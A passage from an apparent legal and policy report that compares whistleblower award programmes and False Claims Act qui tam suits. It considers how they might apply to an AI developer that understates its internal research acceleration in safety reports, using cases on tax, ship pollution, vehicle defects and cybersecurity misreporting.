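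In 2,064 of these claims, the IRS accepted that the whistleblower had raised a valid issue but did not pursue it. That is almost three times the number of claims it paid. These failures came from a shortage of staff or time, not from the high rate of useless tips. The shortage has probably worsened since. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff.

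### What the whistleblower is not told

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential, along with almost everything the IRS learns while checking them. This protects taxpayers, including those falsely accused by a spiteful colleague. But it also prevents the IRS from discussing an audit freely with the whistleblower who prompted it.

Congress loosened the rule in 2019. The IRS must now tell whistleblowers when it refers their information for an audit and when the taxpayer makes a payment connected with it. The office sent 5,646 of these notices in fiscal year 2024, although 30% of those about payments went out late. Whistleblowers can also ask what stage the case has reached. But the IRS doesn't explain in the notices what the auditors have found or misunderstood, so an accountant who could explain a confusing transfer in an hour may never learn that the auditors don't understand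 it, unless they ask.

A banker's case from before the change shows how a whistleblower who hears nothing from the IRS may take the information elsewhere. According to *In re Sealed Case* (Garcia, 2025), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), the banker left a large investment bank in 2005 with hundreds, if not thousands, of pages of internal documents. They showed how Wall Street firms helped offshore hedge funds avoid tax on American dividends. The banker met IRS investigators regularly until March 2006. Two months later, officials from across the agency met to discuss the information, but nobody told the banker. After several months without news, the banker went to *The Wall Street Journal* and then helped a Senate inquiry. IRS auditors later used material from that inquiry to decide what to ask one of the firms, which agreed in 2014 to pay $88 million.

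The IRS also worries about telling whistleblowers too much. When a whistleblower contests an award, the file can contain a lot of the taxpayer's private information. The taxpayer is not a party to the dispute and typically doesn't know about the disclosure. No statute prohibits the whistleblower from passing the information on, though a judge can. The Whistleblower Office has asked Congress to address this.

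### What ten years does to an award

Mandatory awards paid in fiscal year 2024 came an average of 10.87 years after the claim, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*. The Whistleblower Office's work took only 1.09 of those years. The rest went to audits, appeals, collection, waiting for refund rights to expire and disputes over the award, so hiring more people in that office would not shorten the wait much. The office has started paying for the finished parts of a claim while other parts continue, and these early payments made up 89% of the money it awarded that year. But it expects the average wait to rise as its 31,852 open claims grow older.

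Waiting makes an award worth less. Suppose the accountant in the earlier example can expect the full $3 million after 10.87 years. Federal budget rules took 5.7% off awards in fiscal year 2024, leaving about $2.83 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, meaning that $1.05 next year is worth $1 now, the award is worth 2.83/1.05^10.87, or about $1.66 million, on the day of the tip. At 10% a year it is worth about $1 million. If the accountant also sees only a one in four chance of winning, these figures fall to about $416,000 and $250,000, before tax and a lawyer's share. That may be too little for someone who expects to lose a career in the first year. Interest that the taxpayer owes increases the award, but the interest stops accruing once the taxpayer has paid.

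Some whistleblowers die before their cases end. Joseph Insinga, a former executive of the Dutch bank Rabobank, made claims about eight taxpayers and 94 transactions. He died in March 2021 with his case still before the Tax Court, according to The Tax Adviser's *Whistleblower claim survives death*. Bloomberg Tax's *Rabobank Whistleblower Gets IRS Award Denial Reversed on Appeal* (2025) reports that his estate carried on and won an appeal in August 2025. The ruling only sent the claim back for another look.

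### The limits of Tax Court review

A whistleblower who disagrees with a decision under section 7623(b) has 30 days to go to the Tax Court, and can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. But the Tax Court cannot hear the case unless the IRS took some action against the taxpayer, so no court can make the IRS reconsider a good tip it ignored. The D.C. Circuit (2026) applied this rule in April to a whistleblower whose claim the IRS had rejected at the first stage without acting on it.

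In July 2026, the Tax Court slightly expanded whistleblowers' access to review. According to a summary on the legal blog Tax Controversy 360, the court held in *Dee v. Commissioner* that it could review a refusal where the IRS had forwarded the tip to auditors whose examination was still open, even though the auditors had already dealt with the issues. To receive an award, such whistleblowers must still show that their tip contributed to the money collected.

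Whistleblowers have to rely largely on the IRS's own files to show that it used their information. In *Mary Trongone v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Henderson, 2026), the whistleblower filed a claim in October 2012 accusing a company and its majority shareholder of underpaying tax. The IRS refused an award in March 2023. For 2011 and 2012 it produced almost 900 pages, including evidence that its auditors had spotted the shareholder's unreported income five months before they received the tip. It offered very little on the following five years. For those years it argued that the auditors would not have used the tip because it was tainted, although they had received and considered the form and cover letter. Trongone, who had no lawyer, asked for the missing audit files, and the Tax Court refused. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit ordered the IRS to reconsider those five years but left open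 whether Trongone would get an award.

The size of an award can be as hard to settle as the right to one. In the banker's case, the IRS paid 30% for four other firms but only 22% for the one that owed $88 million, because it believed the auditors there had found the scheme on their own. If the whole $88 million counted, the lower rate reduced the award by about $7 million. In September 2025, twenty years after the banker first contacted the agency, the D.C. Circuit found the evidence did not support the IRS's explanation and sent the case back.

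A tip may also lead auditors to a problem the whistleblower never mentioned. Michael Lissack reported one suspected tax problem at a group of property developers, and the IRS then found an unrelated one, an improper deduction for bad debts between the group's companies. The IRS collected a large sum over the debts but refused Lissack a share, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the refusal. Denying awards in such cases makes sense if awards are meant to pay for information, but a whistleblower with a good general suspicion and the wrong details may earn nothing.

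### Unpaid tax as the only way in

The IRS programme applies to an AI developer only if it has unpaid tax. Companies do not report the pace of their research on tax returns. Even the federal research credit depends on how much a company spends on research, not on how soon it gets results.

Understating internal acceleration could still reduce a developer's tax bill in some circumstances. Suppose a developer transfers model rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. US tax law requires it to charge a price like the one unrelated companies would agree on. If research is speeding up more than the developer admits, the rights may be worth more than the price it used, and it may owe more tax. An insider would need to see the valuation as well as the research data. A developer that is losing money might owe no income tax for years, so the IRS would have nothing to share with the insider.

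A qui tam suit would let a whistleblower proceed without waiting for the IRS to act, but since 1986 the False Claims Act has excluded claims and statements made under the federal tax code. The exclusion leaves the IRS to decide which taxpayers to pursue. Without it, relators could turn honest disagreements about complicated tax rules into fraud suits for triple damages, and they would often need records that the IRS must keep confidential.

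New York has allowed qui tam suits over state and local taxes since 2010. The defendant must have at least $1 million in income or sales in a year covered by the case, and the alleged damages must exceed $350,000. In 2023 the state extended the law to people who knowingly avoid tax by not filing a return. Because tax records are secret, relators must get the Attorney General's approval before they ask a court to make the tax department hand them over.

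The largest case under this law was against the phone company Sprint. The firm Empire State Ventures sued in 2011, and the Attorney General took over the following year. The state accused Sprint of failing to collect and pay more than $100 million in sales tax on flat-rate phone plans because it treated part of each monthly charge as untaxed. Sprint's bills and tax returns showed what it had charged and paid, so the main dispute was over what the law required. New York's highest court let the case proceed in 2015. Sprint settled for $330 million in December 2018, and Empire State Ventures received $62.7 million, or 19%. The case took almost eight years, not much less than an average IRS claim.

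### Oil record books

Ship pollution law is a closer precedent for a false safety report. An international treaty, MARPOL, requires large ships to clean the oily waste water from their engine rooms before pumping it into the sea, and to log each discharge in an oil record book. Some crews save time and money by pumping the waste straight overboard through a bypass known as a magic pipe. The United States usually cannot prosecute a foreign ship for dumping waste this way on the high seas, but it can prosecute the operator if the ship then enters an American port with a false record book.

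The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets the judge give up to half of the fine to whoever supplied information that led to the conviction. There is no minimum award, and the share comes only from fines under that Act, not from fines for related crimes such as obstruction of justice. The awards can still be very large by a sailor's standards. In a 2007 case against the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, twelve crew members received $437,500 each.

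These records are unusually easy to disprove because much of the evidence is on the ship. Investigators can compare them with measurements of the waste tanks and the amount of waste the engines normally produce. They can also take pipes apart and look for oil where there should be none. A crew member can tell them which pipe to open and, if someone has removed it, often has photographs of it in place. The Coast Guard can keep the ship in port until the owner posts a bond and agrees to make witnesses available.

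The case of the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* depended on such an insider. In August 2013 Christopher Keays, a newly hired engineer, found a magic pipe and recorded it on his phone. He left the ship in Southampton and told the British authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. During the illegal discharge, the engineers had run clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment so that the electronic log showed a legitimate discharge. An inspector who compared the record book with that log would have found no discrepancy. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $40 million in 2016, and a judge later awarded Keays about $1 million.

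### Hyundai and Kia's engines

Congress set up an award programme for vehicle safety in 2015. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Only employees and contractors of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers can claim an award. Their tips can concern a dangerous defect or a failure to report one as the law requires.

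The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2015 Hyundai recalled about 470,000 cars in the United States because their engines could seize while the cars were moving. It blamed metal debris from a manufacturing problem at its Alabama plant. Kim flew to Washington in August 2016 with internal documents indicating that the company knew of a wider problem and was not doing enough about it. Hyundai fired him that November and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In March 2017, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled about 1.2 million more vehicles.

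NHTSA accused the companies of recalling vehicles too late and giving it inaccurate information. They settled in November 2020 for penalties the agency put at $210 million. The companies had to pay $81 million of this in cash immediately. The rest was money they had to spend on safety or penalties they would owe only if they broke the agreement. In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, 30% of the cash. He had waited a little over five years, about half as long as the average recipient of a mandatory IRS award.

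NHTSA could check Kim's claims independently. Cars outside the first recall were breaking down in the same way, and the agency could examine their engines and the companies' repair and warranty records. The broken engines showed that the first recall had been too small, but the agency needed internal documents like Kim's to establish when the companies had realised this.

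## Qui tam: how a private person sues for the government

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf, while whistleblowers who go to the SEC, the IRS or NHTSA hand over evidence and wait for officials to act. Congress passed the Act in 1863 because contractors were cheating the Union army, and it promised half of the proceeds to anyone who sued them successfully. These suits are called "qui tam" suits, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself, and the person who sues is called a relator. In 1943 Congress cut the reward and barred suits based on anything the government already knew, and few people sued after that. Senator Charles Grassley led Congress in reviving the system in 1986. The new law raised damages from double to triple, increased the old $2,000 penalty, guaranteed most successful relators a minimum share and protected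 them from retaliation. Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal year 1987 and 1,297 in fiscal year 2025.

### From a sealed complaint to a judgment

Suppose an engineer discovers that a company has billed the Air Force $10,000 each for 200 safety tests that it never ran. The engineer's lawyer files a complaint with a federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the company can see it. The lawyer also sends the Justice Department a copy, along with a written account of substantially all the important evidence the engineer has.

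Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good cause. Government lawyers interview the engineer, ask the Air Force what it thought it was buying, and can demand documents and testimony from the company. The seal gives them time to do this before the company knows exactly what it is accused of. Investigations often take years, and the seal can keep the public from hearing about the fraud for that long.

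The department then decides whether to join the suit, which lawyers call intervening. If it joins, it runs the case. The engineer remains a party, but the department can settle over the engineer's objection if a judge finds the settlement fair. If the department declines, the engineer can continue alone, and the department can still join later if it has a good reason.

The department can also have the suit dismissed. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the department can do so even after first declining to join the suit, as long as it joins before asking for dismissal. Judges should refuse only in exceptional cases.

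Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine ended this way. According to *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a decision of the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), the research firm Ventavia hired Jackson in September 2020 to oversee some of the vaccine's trial sites. About two weeks later, she reported concerns about the trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued, and later alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data. She argued that the agency would not otherwise have authorised the vaccine, which the government then bought.

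The department first declined to join the case, then joined to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for evidence. The Fifth Circuit approved the dismissal on 13 November 2026. Jackson also lost a separate retaliation claim because the complaint did not adequately show that she had done something the Act protects or that Ventavia knew of it. A suit over a false AI safety report would also accuse a company of misleading officials, and a government that depended on the company's models might have similar reasons to end the suit.

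If a suit survives, the relator or the department must prove that, more likely than not, the company made a false claim, it knew the claim was false or was reckless about it, and the falsehood was material.

### What the engineer could earn

The company owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. A judge can reduce the triple amount to double the loss if the company quickly confesses and cooperates. Each penalty is between $14,308 and $28,619 (eCFR, *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*, 2026). These amounts date from July 2025 and would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

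A relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government joins and 25% to 30% if it does not. If the tests were worthless and the government lost the full $2 million, the engineer's case would come out as follows:

| | Lowest penalties | Highest penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | $6.00 million | $6.00 million |
| Penalties for 200 invoices | $2.86 million | $5.72 million |
| Total owed | $8.86 million | $11.72 million |
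| Engineer's share if the government joins | $1.33–2.22 million | $1.76–2.93 million |
| Engineer's share if it declines | $2.22–2.66 million | $2.93–3.52 million |

Most successful cases end in a settlement for less, often around double damages. The engineer would receive between $600,000 and $1 million from a $4 million settlement if the government had joined the case. The company would also owe the engineer's reasonable legal fees.

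If the government declines to join the suit, the engineer's higher share makes up for only a modest drop in the odds of winning. At the middle of each range, the engineer gets 20% of the recovery with the government's help and 27.5% without it. For the same recovery, suing alone is worth as much only if the chance of winning is at least 73% (20/27.5) of what it would have been with the government.

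Penalties can far exceed the damages when a company sends many small bills. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas* says a jury found that a medical practice had submitted tens of thousands of false claims to Medicare, costing taxpayers over $2 million. At today's minimum penalty per violation, 20,000 violations would bring $286 million in penalties. The actual judgment was $8.2 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued in June that the judgment sought by the relator, Cheryl Taylor, would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

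### Who can sue, and when

Under the first-to-file rule, once the engineer has filed, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts while the first is pending. Because the complaint is secret, a colleague with better evidence may spend months preparing a suit without knowing that the engineer has already filed. At the SEC the two could share an award. Under the False Claims Act they would have to agree to work together before filing, or the colleague could wait to see whether the first suit failed.

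A second rule, the public disclosure bar, restricts suits based on information that is already public. Unless the government objects, a judge must dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report, audit or investigation, or in a federal hearing involving the government. The bar does not apply if the person suing is an "original source". Insiders qualify if they gave the government the information before it became public, or if they have independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and gave it to the government before suing. An insider at an AI company who goes to a journalist before the government may therefore put the suit at risk.

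Under Rule 9(b), a complaint alleging fraud in federal court must also set out roughly who made which false statement, when and how, usually before the relator can demand any of the company's documents. Deidra Gentry, a sales representative at a Texas rehabilitation hospital, alleged that its doctors had rubber-stamped admissions chosen by sales staff. In November 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, partly because the complaint did not meet this standard, as ArentFox Schiff reported in *Fifth Circuit Judge Questions Constitutionality of the FCA's Qui Tam Provision*.

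This rule favours people who see both the misconduct and the bills. A researcher may know exactly how an AI developer misdescribed its work but have never seen an invoice. Appeals courts disagree about whether a relator must identify a particular false bill or can instead offer reliable evidence that the company submitted false bills.

The first-to-file rule and the public disclosure bar reward filing quickly, while Rule 9(b) penalizes anyone who files before assembling the details. The Act has no equivalent of the SEC's 120-day period for employees who report internally first, so if an employee gives the company time to fix a problem, a colleague can file first. The SEC largely excludes compliance staff and auditors, but the Act does not, so an AI company's safety auditor could sue without waiting if the false statement involved government money.

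### More control than a tipster, and more exposure

The SEC or the IRS can decline to act on a good tip, and the tipster can do little about it. In a qui tam suit, the Justice Department has to tell the court whether it will join, and if it declines, the relator can continue without it. The relator can also demand evidence from the company, object to a settlement at a hearing and ask a judge to set the award.

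Suing gives the engineer this control but carries more burdens and risks than filing a tip. Most courts don't let relators represent themselves, because the claim belongs to the government, so the engineer must find a lawyer willing to take the case. The engineer's name usually becomes public when the court lifts the seal. If the government declines to take over the case and the suit turns out to be clearly frivolous or meant to harass, a judge can order the engineer to pay the company's legal fees.

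### Record figures for 2025

The 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025 were a record, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened another 401 matters itself. The table uses the totals in the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*:

| | Government joined | Government declined |
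|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments, 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Awards to relators, 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
| Settlements and judgments since October 1986 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Awards to relators since October 1986 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

Declined suits produced 43% of the qui tam total in 2025, compared with 13% over the whole period. But the government may never collect much of the 2025 money. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that three health care verdicts still on appeal account for about $2.8 billion of the year's total. Relators' awards depend on the money collected and are normally at least 25% of it in declined suits, so awards of $44 million imply that defendants had paid no more than about $177 million.

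When the government joins a suit, that is a strong sign the suit will succeed. The Justice Department has usually joined about a quarter of suits or fewer. If it joined a quarter of the 18,253 filed since 1986, the suits it joined have brought in an average of about $11.6 million each, and the rest about $570,000. Some suits are still open, so both averages could change. The gap overstates the value of the government's help, because the department picks the strongest cases.

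Most of this experience comes from medicine. Cases with the health department as the main client have produced 77% of all qui tam money since 1986, and Defense Department cases have produced 8%. But the mix is changing, and of the 317 additional suits in 2025, 221 concerned neither department.

### Weak suits and late ones

Critics argue that letting almost anyone sue produces too many weak cases. A company facing triple damages and thousands of penalties may settle a claim it would probably defeat. If it fights and wins, it may still have paid lawyers for years. These suits also burden agencies, as the government argued in Jackson's case.

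Defenders reply that the system already discourages weak suits. Relators' lawyers usually work for a share of the proceeds and have little reason to take a hopeless case, courts dismiss vague complaints early under Rule 9(b), and the government can dismiss the worst of the rest. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, published by the Anti-Fraud Coalition, which represents whistleblowers' lawyers, cites the $2.29 billion from declined suits as evidence that those suits are valuable.

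That figure is weak evidence while so much of it remains uncollected, and the 2022 results are better. Declined suits brought in $1.2 billion that year, more than the suits the government joined, and earned relators $351 million. Most of the $1.2 billion came from the drug company Biogen, which paid $900 million to settle claims that it had given doctors kickbacks. So the department does sometimes turn down a suit that is well worth pursuing. It is harder to judge whether such cases justify the cost of the weak ones, because the department publishes what declined suits bring in but not what companies and agencies spend on them.

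The Act may also tempt relators to wait, since the award grows as long as the fraud continues. Suppose the testing company sends 100 false invoices a year and the engineer has evidence of two years' worth. Waiting another year would increase the award by half. But if someone else sues or exposes the fraud during that year with probability *h*, the engineer's expected award rises only if 1.5 × (1 − *h*) > 1, so *h* must be below one third. In general, waiting for an award to grow by a fraction *g* raises the expected award only if *h* is less than *g*/(1 + *g*).

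The first-to-file rule therefore discourages delay most when many employees know about the fraud. It would discourage delay less at an AI developer where only a handful of people had seen the true estimate of internal acceleration. The Justice Department can also recommend a smaller share for a relator who delayed, and the time limit for suing, usually six years, eventually removes the oldest violations from the case. Neither of these incentives helps the public much if a false safety report does its harm in the first few months.

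### Can Congress let private people enforce the law?

Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the President, requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how the government appoints its officers. Opponents of qui tam suits argue that suing on the government's behalf is an executive job, and that relators do it without an appointment or enough supervision from the President.

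The Supreme Court has never settled whether qui tam suits violate Article II. In *Polansky*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" that they do, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wanted the Court to consider those arguments in an appropriate case.

A judge in Florida soon accepted one of those arguments. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they used false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join. On 30 September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case, ruling that Zafirov was acting as an officer of the United States without a proper appointment. The ruling, recounted in Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues*, went against every appeals court that had decided the issue.

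The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed it on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Branch, 2026). The court reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position and that a relator does not. A relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment and cannot pass to a replacement. The court compared relators to a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee and might see fifty in a year or none. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that the surgeon was not an officer.

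Mizelle had relied on a permanent "office of relator" that different people fill over time. The appeals court found no such office in the Act or any other law. It did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority, and it sent the case back to the district court to consider the two remaining arguments, about executive power and the President's duty to execute the laws.

Those arguments depend less on what a relator is than on how much control the President keeps. According to Doyle's report for the Congressional Research Service, earlier courts thought the government had enough control. Jackson's case supports that view, since the department ended a suit it had declined to join. But a relator still chooses whom to accuse and runs the litigation from day to day if the government declines to join. The two sides also disagree about history. In its reply brief in Zafirov's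 case, the United States (2025) argued that history shows the Act is constitutional. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in Taylor's case, countered that abuses had led qui tam suits to decline in England and that early American laws do not support the modern Act.

Two other appeals could produce a different answer. In the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, the drug company Janssen is challenging a $1.64 billion award over its marketing of HIV drugs. The court heard the case in March 2026 and then sent it to mediation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The case could therefore settle without a ruling.

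Taylor's case is before the Fifth Circuit, whose full court upheld qui tam suits in 2001. Two of its judges have since called for reconsidering that ruling. One of them, Stuart Kyle Duncan, did so in a case where the court threw out a $28.7 million verdict that relators had won without the government, as Sidley reported in *Fifth Circuit Concurrence Finds FCA's Qui Tam Device Unconstitutional* (2025). The Justice Department is defending the Act in Taylor's appeal, according to *DOJ Defends FCA's Qui Tam Constitutionality At 5th Circ* (Lyskawa, 2026).

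The Supreme Court declined to take up the constitutional question in May 2026, in a case involving the drug company Eli Lilly, as Dinsmore noted in *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. For now, relators in every circuit can continue without the government. If the Court later barred them from doing so, the Justice Department could still sue over false claims, but a whistleblower could no longer proceed after the department refused. Award programmes like the SEC's would be much less exposed to this objection, because government officials decide which cases to bring.

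## When a false report by an AI developer counts as a false claim

A relator suing an AI developer under the False Claims Act has to connect the developer's lie to federal money that the developer either asked for or already owed. Developers aren't paid for the safety reports that California and New York require, so a suit over one of those would almost certainly fail, but a suit over a false report that a federal contract requires could succeed.

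### What a relator has to prove

Liability under the Act usually requires a claim, which means a request for federal money or property. Invoices under a contract and requests to draw on a grant both count. A developer that sells through a reseller can also be liable, because the Act covers anyone who causes someone else to submit a false claim.

The claim must be false or misleading. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a mental health clinic in Massachusetts had billed Medicaid using codes for particular services and types of staff, but many of the staff lacked the licences or supervision that the state required. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be a misleading half-truth even if every word on it is accurate. But a bill for a month's access to an AI model implies nothing about how fast the developer's research is going. If the developer had understated that pace,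 the bill would be misleading only if the contract required accurate reporting.

It is harder to show that an estimate is false than that a licence is missing. In *AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a doctor's prognosis for a hospice patient is not false merely because another doctor reasonably disagrees, but can be false if the doctor who gave it did not believe it. The Third Circuit rejected part of this reasoning a year later and let juries weigh competing medical opinions. An understatement would count as false under either approach, because the developer's own evidence contradicts it.

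The company must also have known that the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly ignored the risk. *SuperValu* (2023) concerned pharmacies that were supposed to charge government health programmes their "usual and customary" prices. They reported their list prices, although many customers paid a lower, discounted price. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the test was what the pharmacies themselves had believed. "Internal acceleration" is at least as ambiguous as "usual and customary". If a contract required a developer to report it, the developer could not defend a false report by finding a narrow definition afterwards, provided that its emails showed it had understood the question and known the honest answer.

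In a large company, the research team may know that acceleration is 2.5 while the sales team, without knowing this, signs a form that puts it at 1.5. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit threw out a verdict against the contractor SAIC, which had certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The jury had been free to combine what different employees knew, and the court ruled that this was not enough to show that the company knew its statements were false. A relator would therefore want evidence that someone who knew the true figure also knew what the company was telling the government, or that the people who signed had avoided asking.

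Finally, the falsehood must be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Court in *Escobar* called this standard demanding. A violation is not material merely because the contract labels the requirement a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay. The Court did not accept, for example, that every provider with a foreign stapler would be committing fraud if a health contract required American-made ones. If the government usually refuses to pay when it discovers a certain kind of violation, that suggests the violation is material. If it knows about the violation and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the violation is not material.

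### A false report to a regulator that pays nothing

Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services that AI has made its research 1.3 times faster, and that it therefore sees little risk of losing control of its models, but its internal estimates centre on 2.5 times. The developer has not asked anyone for money, so the report is not an ordinary false claim.

Relators have tried to get around this with the reverse false claim, a false statement made to avoid paying money already owed to the government. In a typical case, an oil company understates how much it pumped from federal land and so pays too little in royalties. The argument for extending this to safety reports is that a company that hides a violation also avoids the fine. If that were enough, almost any regulatory offence that carries a fine could lead to a qui tam suit.

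Jeffrey Simoneaux made this argument against the chemical company DuPont. He had worked at its sulphuric acid plant in Burnside, Louisiana, and said that the plant leaked toxic gas and that the company did not tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to inform the agency of evidence that a chemical presents a substantial risk, and violators can face civil penalties. Simoneaux argued that DuPont already owed those penalties and was concealing the debt.

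The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Simoneaux v. du Pont* (2016). The False Claims Act defines an obligation as an "established duty, whether or not fixed". The words "whether or not fixed" favored Simoneaux, since nobody had yet calculated what DuPont might owe, but the court focused on "established". The chemical law required DuPont to report the leaks, but DuPont would have no duty to pay anything until the EPA assessed a penalty. The agency could decide to seek a small penalty or none.

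The law firm Kasowitz Benson Torres brought a larger case against BASF and other makers of isocyanates, chemicals used in polyurethane foam and coatings. The firm alleged that they had withheld evidence of health risks from the EPA for years. In *Kasowitz v. BASF* (2019), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the Fifth Circuit that unassessed penalties were not an obligation. The firm also argued that the withheld information was government property, since the companies were legally required to hand it over. The court rejected this too, because a duty to report information to an agency does not make that information the agency's property.

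The outcome can differ if the law creates the debt automatically. Importers must mark most foreign goods with their country of origin, and those that don't can owe an extra duty of 10% of the goods' value. In a 2016 case against the pipe-fitting company Victaulic, the Third Circuit held that concealing unmarked goods could be a reverse false claim, because importing the goods creates the duty and no official has to decide whether to impose it.

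Penalties for false AI safety reports resemble those in DuPont, not those in Victaulic. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and the developer owes nothing until a court orders payment. Any penalty would also go to California, while the federal Act protects only federal money. California's own False Claims Act covers money owed to the state, but its definition of an obligation is similar and its courts often follow federal decisions. A relator would probably lose there too, because the developer would not yet owe the penalty.

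The reasoning in *Simoneaux* and *Kasowitz* leaves room for a narrow exception. A company may have an established duty to pay once a regulator has imposed a penalty, or once the company has signed a settlement that fixes a payment for each future violation. A false report that concealed a later violation could then be a reverse false claim. But a relator could use this route only after someone had already caught the developer once.

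### When the regulator's approval leads to a sale

A false report to a regulator can also lead to an ordinary claim if the government buys the product because the regulator approved it. Two former employees of the drug company Gilead alleged that it used ingredients from an unapproved factory in China and misled the FDA about them. Federal health programmes then paid for the drugs. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed, even though the FDA had not withdrawn its approval. In 2016 the First Circuit rejected a similar suit over a medical device, partly because the FDA had left the device on the market after hearing the allegations.

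The Gilead case never reached a trial on these allegations. The government told the Supreme Court in 2018 that it would seek to dismiss the suit because the litigation would burden the FDA with demands for documents and testimony. The government gave much the same reason for ending Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's vaccine.

An AI case of this type would require a rule that federal agencies buy only models that have passed some official review. The voluntary federal testing scheme that Hess described in July might develop into such a requirement. Even then, a relator would have to show that the understatement helped the model pass. Reviewers who check whether a model can help build weapons might not care how much it speeds up its maker's research.

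### Contractors that misreported their cybersecurity

The best precedents for a successful AI case come from cybersecurity. Defence contractors have to protect sensitive government information on their networks and, since late 2020, many have had to give the Defense Department a score for how well they do it. The department rarely checks these scores itself, just as it would probably have to take an AI developer's word about its research. In each of these four settlements, an insider started the case:

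| Company and year | Alleged misrepresentation | Settlement | Relator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Overstated its compliance with security rules in Defense Department and NASA contracts | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | Left an inflated security score in place after a consultant had corrected it | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Illumina, 2025 | Sold agencies gene sequencers with security weaknesses while claiming to meet recognised standards | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
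| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | Submitted a score that did not describe the laboratory's real computer system | $875,000 | $201,250 |

MORSECORP's case is the closest to an AI developer understating its acceleration. In January 2021 the company reported a cybersecurity score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The government didn't have to prove that its own way of measuring security was better, because the company already had the lower score and had not reported it. An AI developer that estimated its acceleration at 2.5 internally but reported 1.5 would be in a similar position, except that the cybersecurity score comes from a checklist of 110 requirements, and no such checklist exists for acceleration.

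Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus, although the government said no such campus-wide system existed. The government also said the laboratory doing the work had gone without antivirus software for years. The relators, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, had worked on the university's cybersecurity compliance team. Employees who check an AI developer's compliance with its safety framework could sue in the same way.

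The government could bring these cases without waiting for a disaster. It maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had ever broken into the machines. On the same reasoning, a relator could sue over a false AI report before the concealed risk had hurt anyone.

These cases do not prove that an AI suit would win. The defendants settled without admitting liability, so no court finally decided whether the false scores were material. Aerojet settled on the second day of its trial. Suits also fail when the contract does not contain the promise the relator says was broken. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a suit alleging that Dell had sold the government computers with hidden security flaws, partly because the relator had not identified any requirement that the computers be free of them.

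The nearest precedent for false research results involves grants. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that a laboratory technician had falsified mouse data that researchers then used in grant applications and progress reports. Joseph Thomas, a former colleague of the technician, brought the suit and received $33.75 million. The government had given Duke some of the grant money because of the fabricated results, so the lie was clearly linked to the payment.

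### The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers

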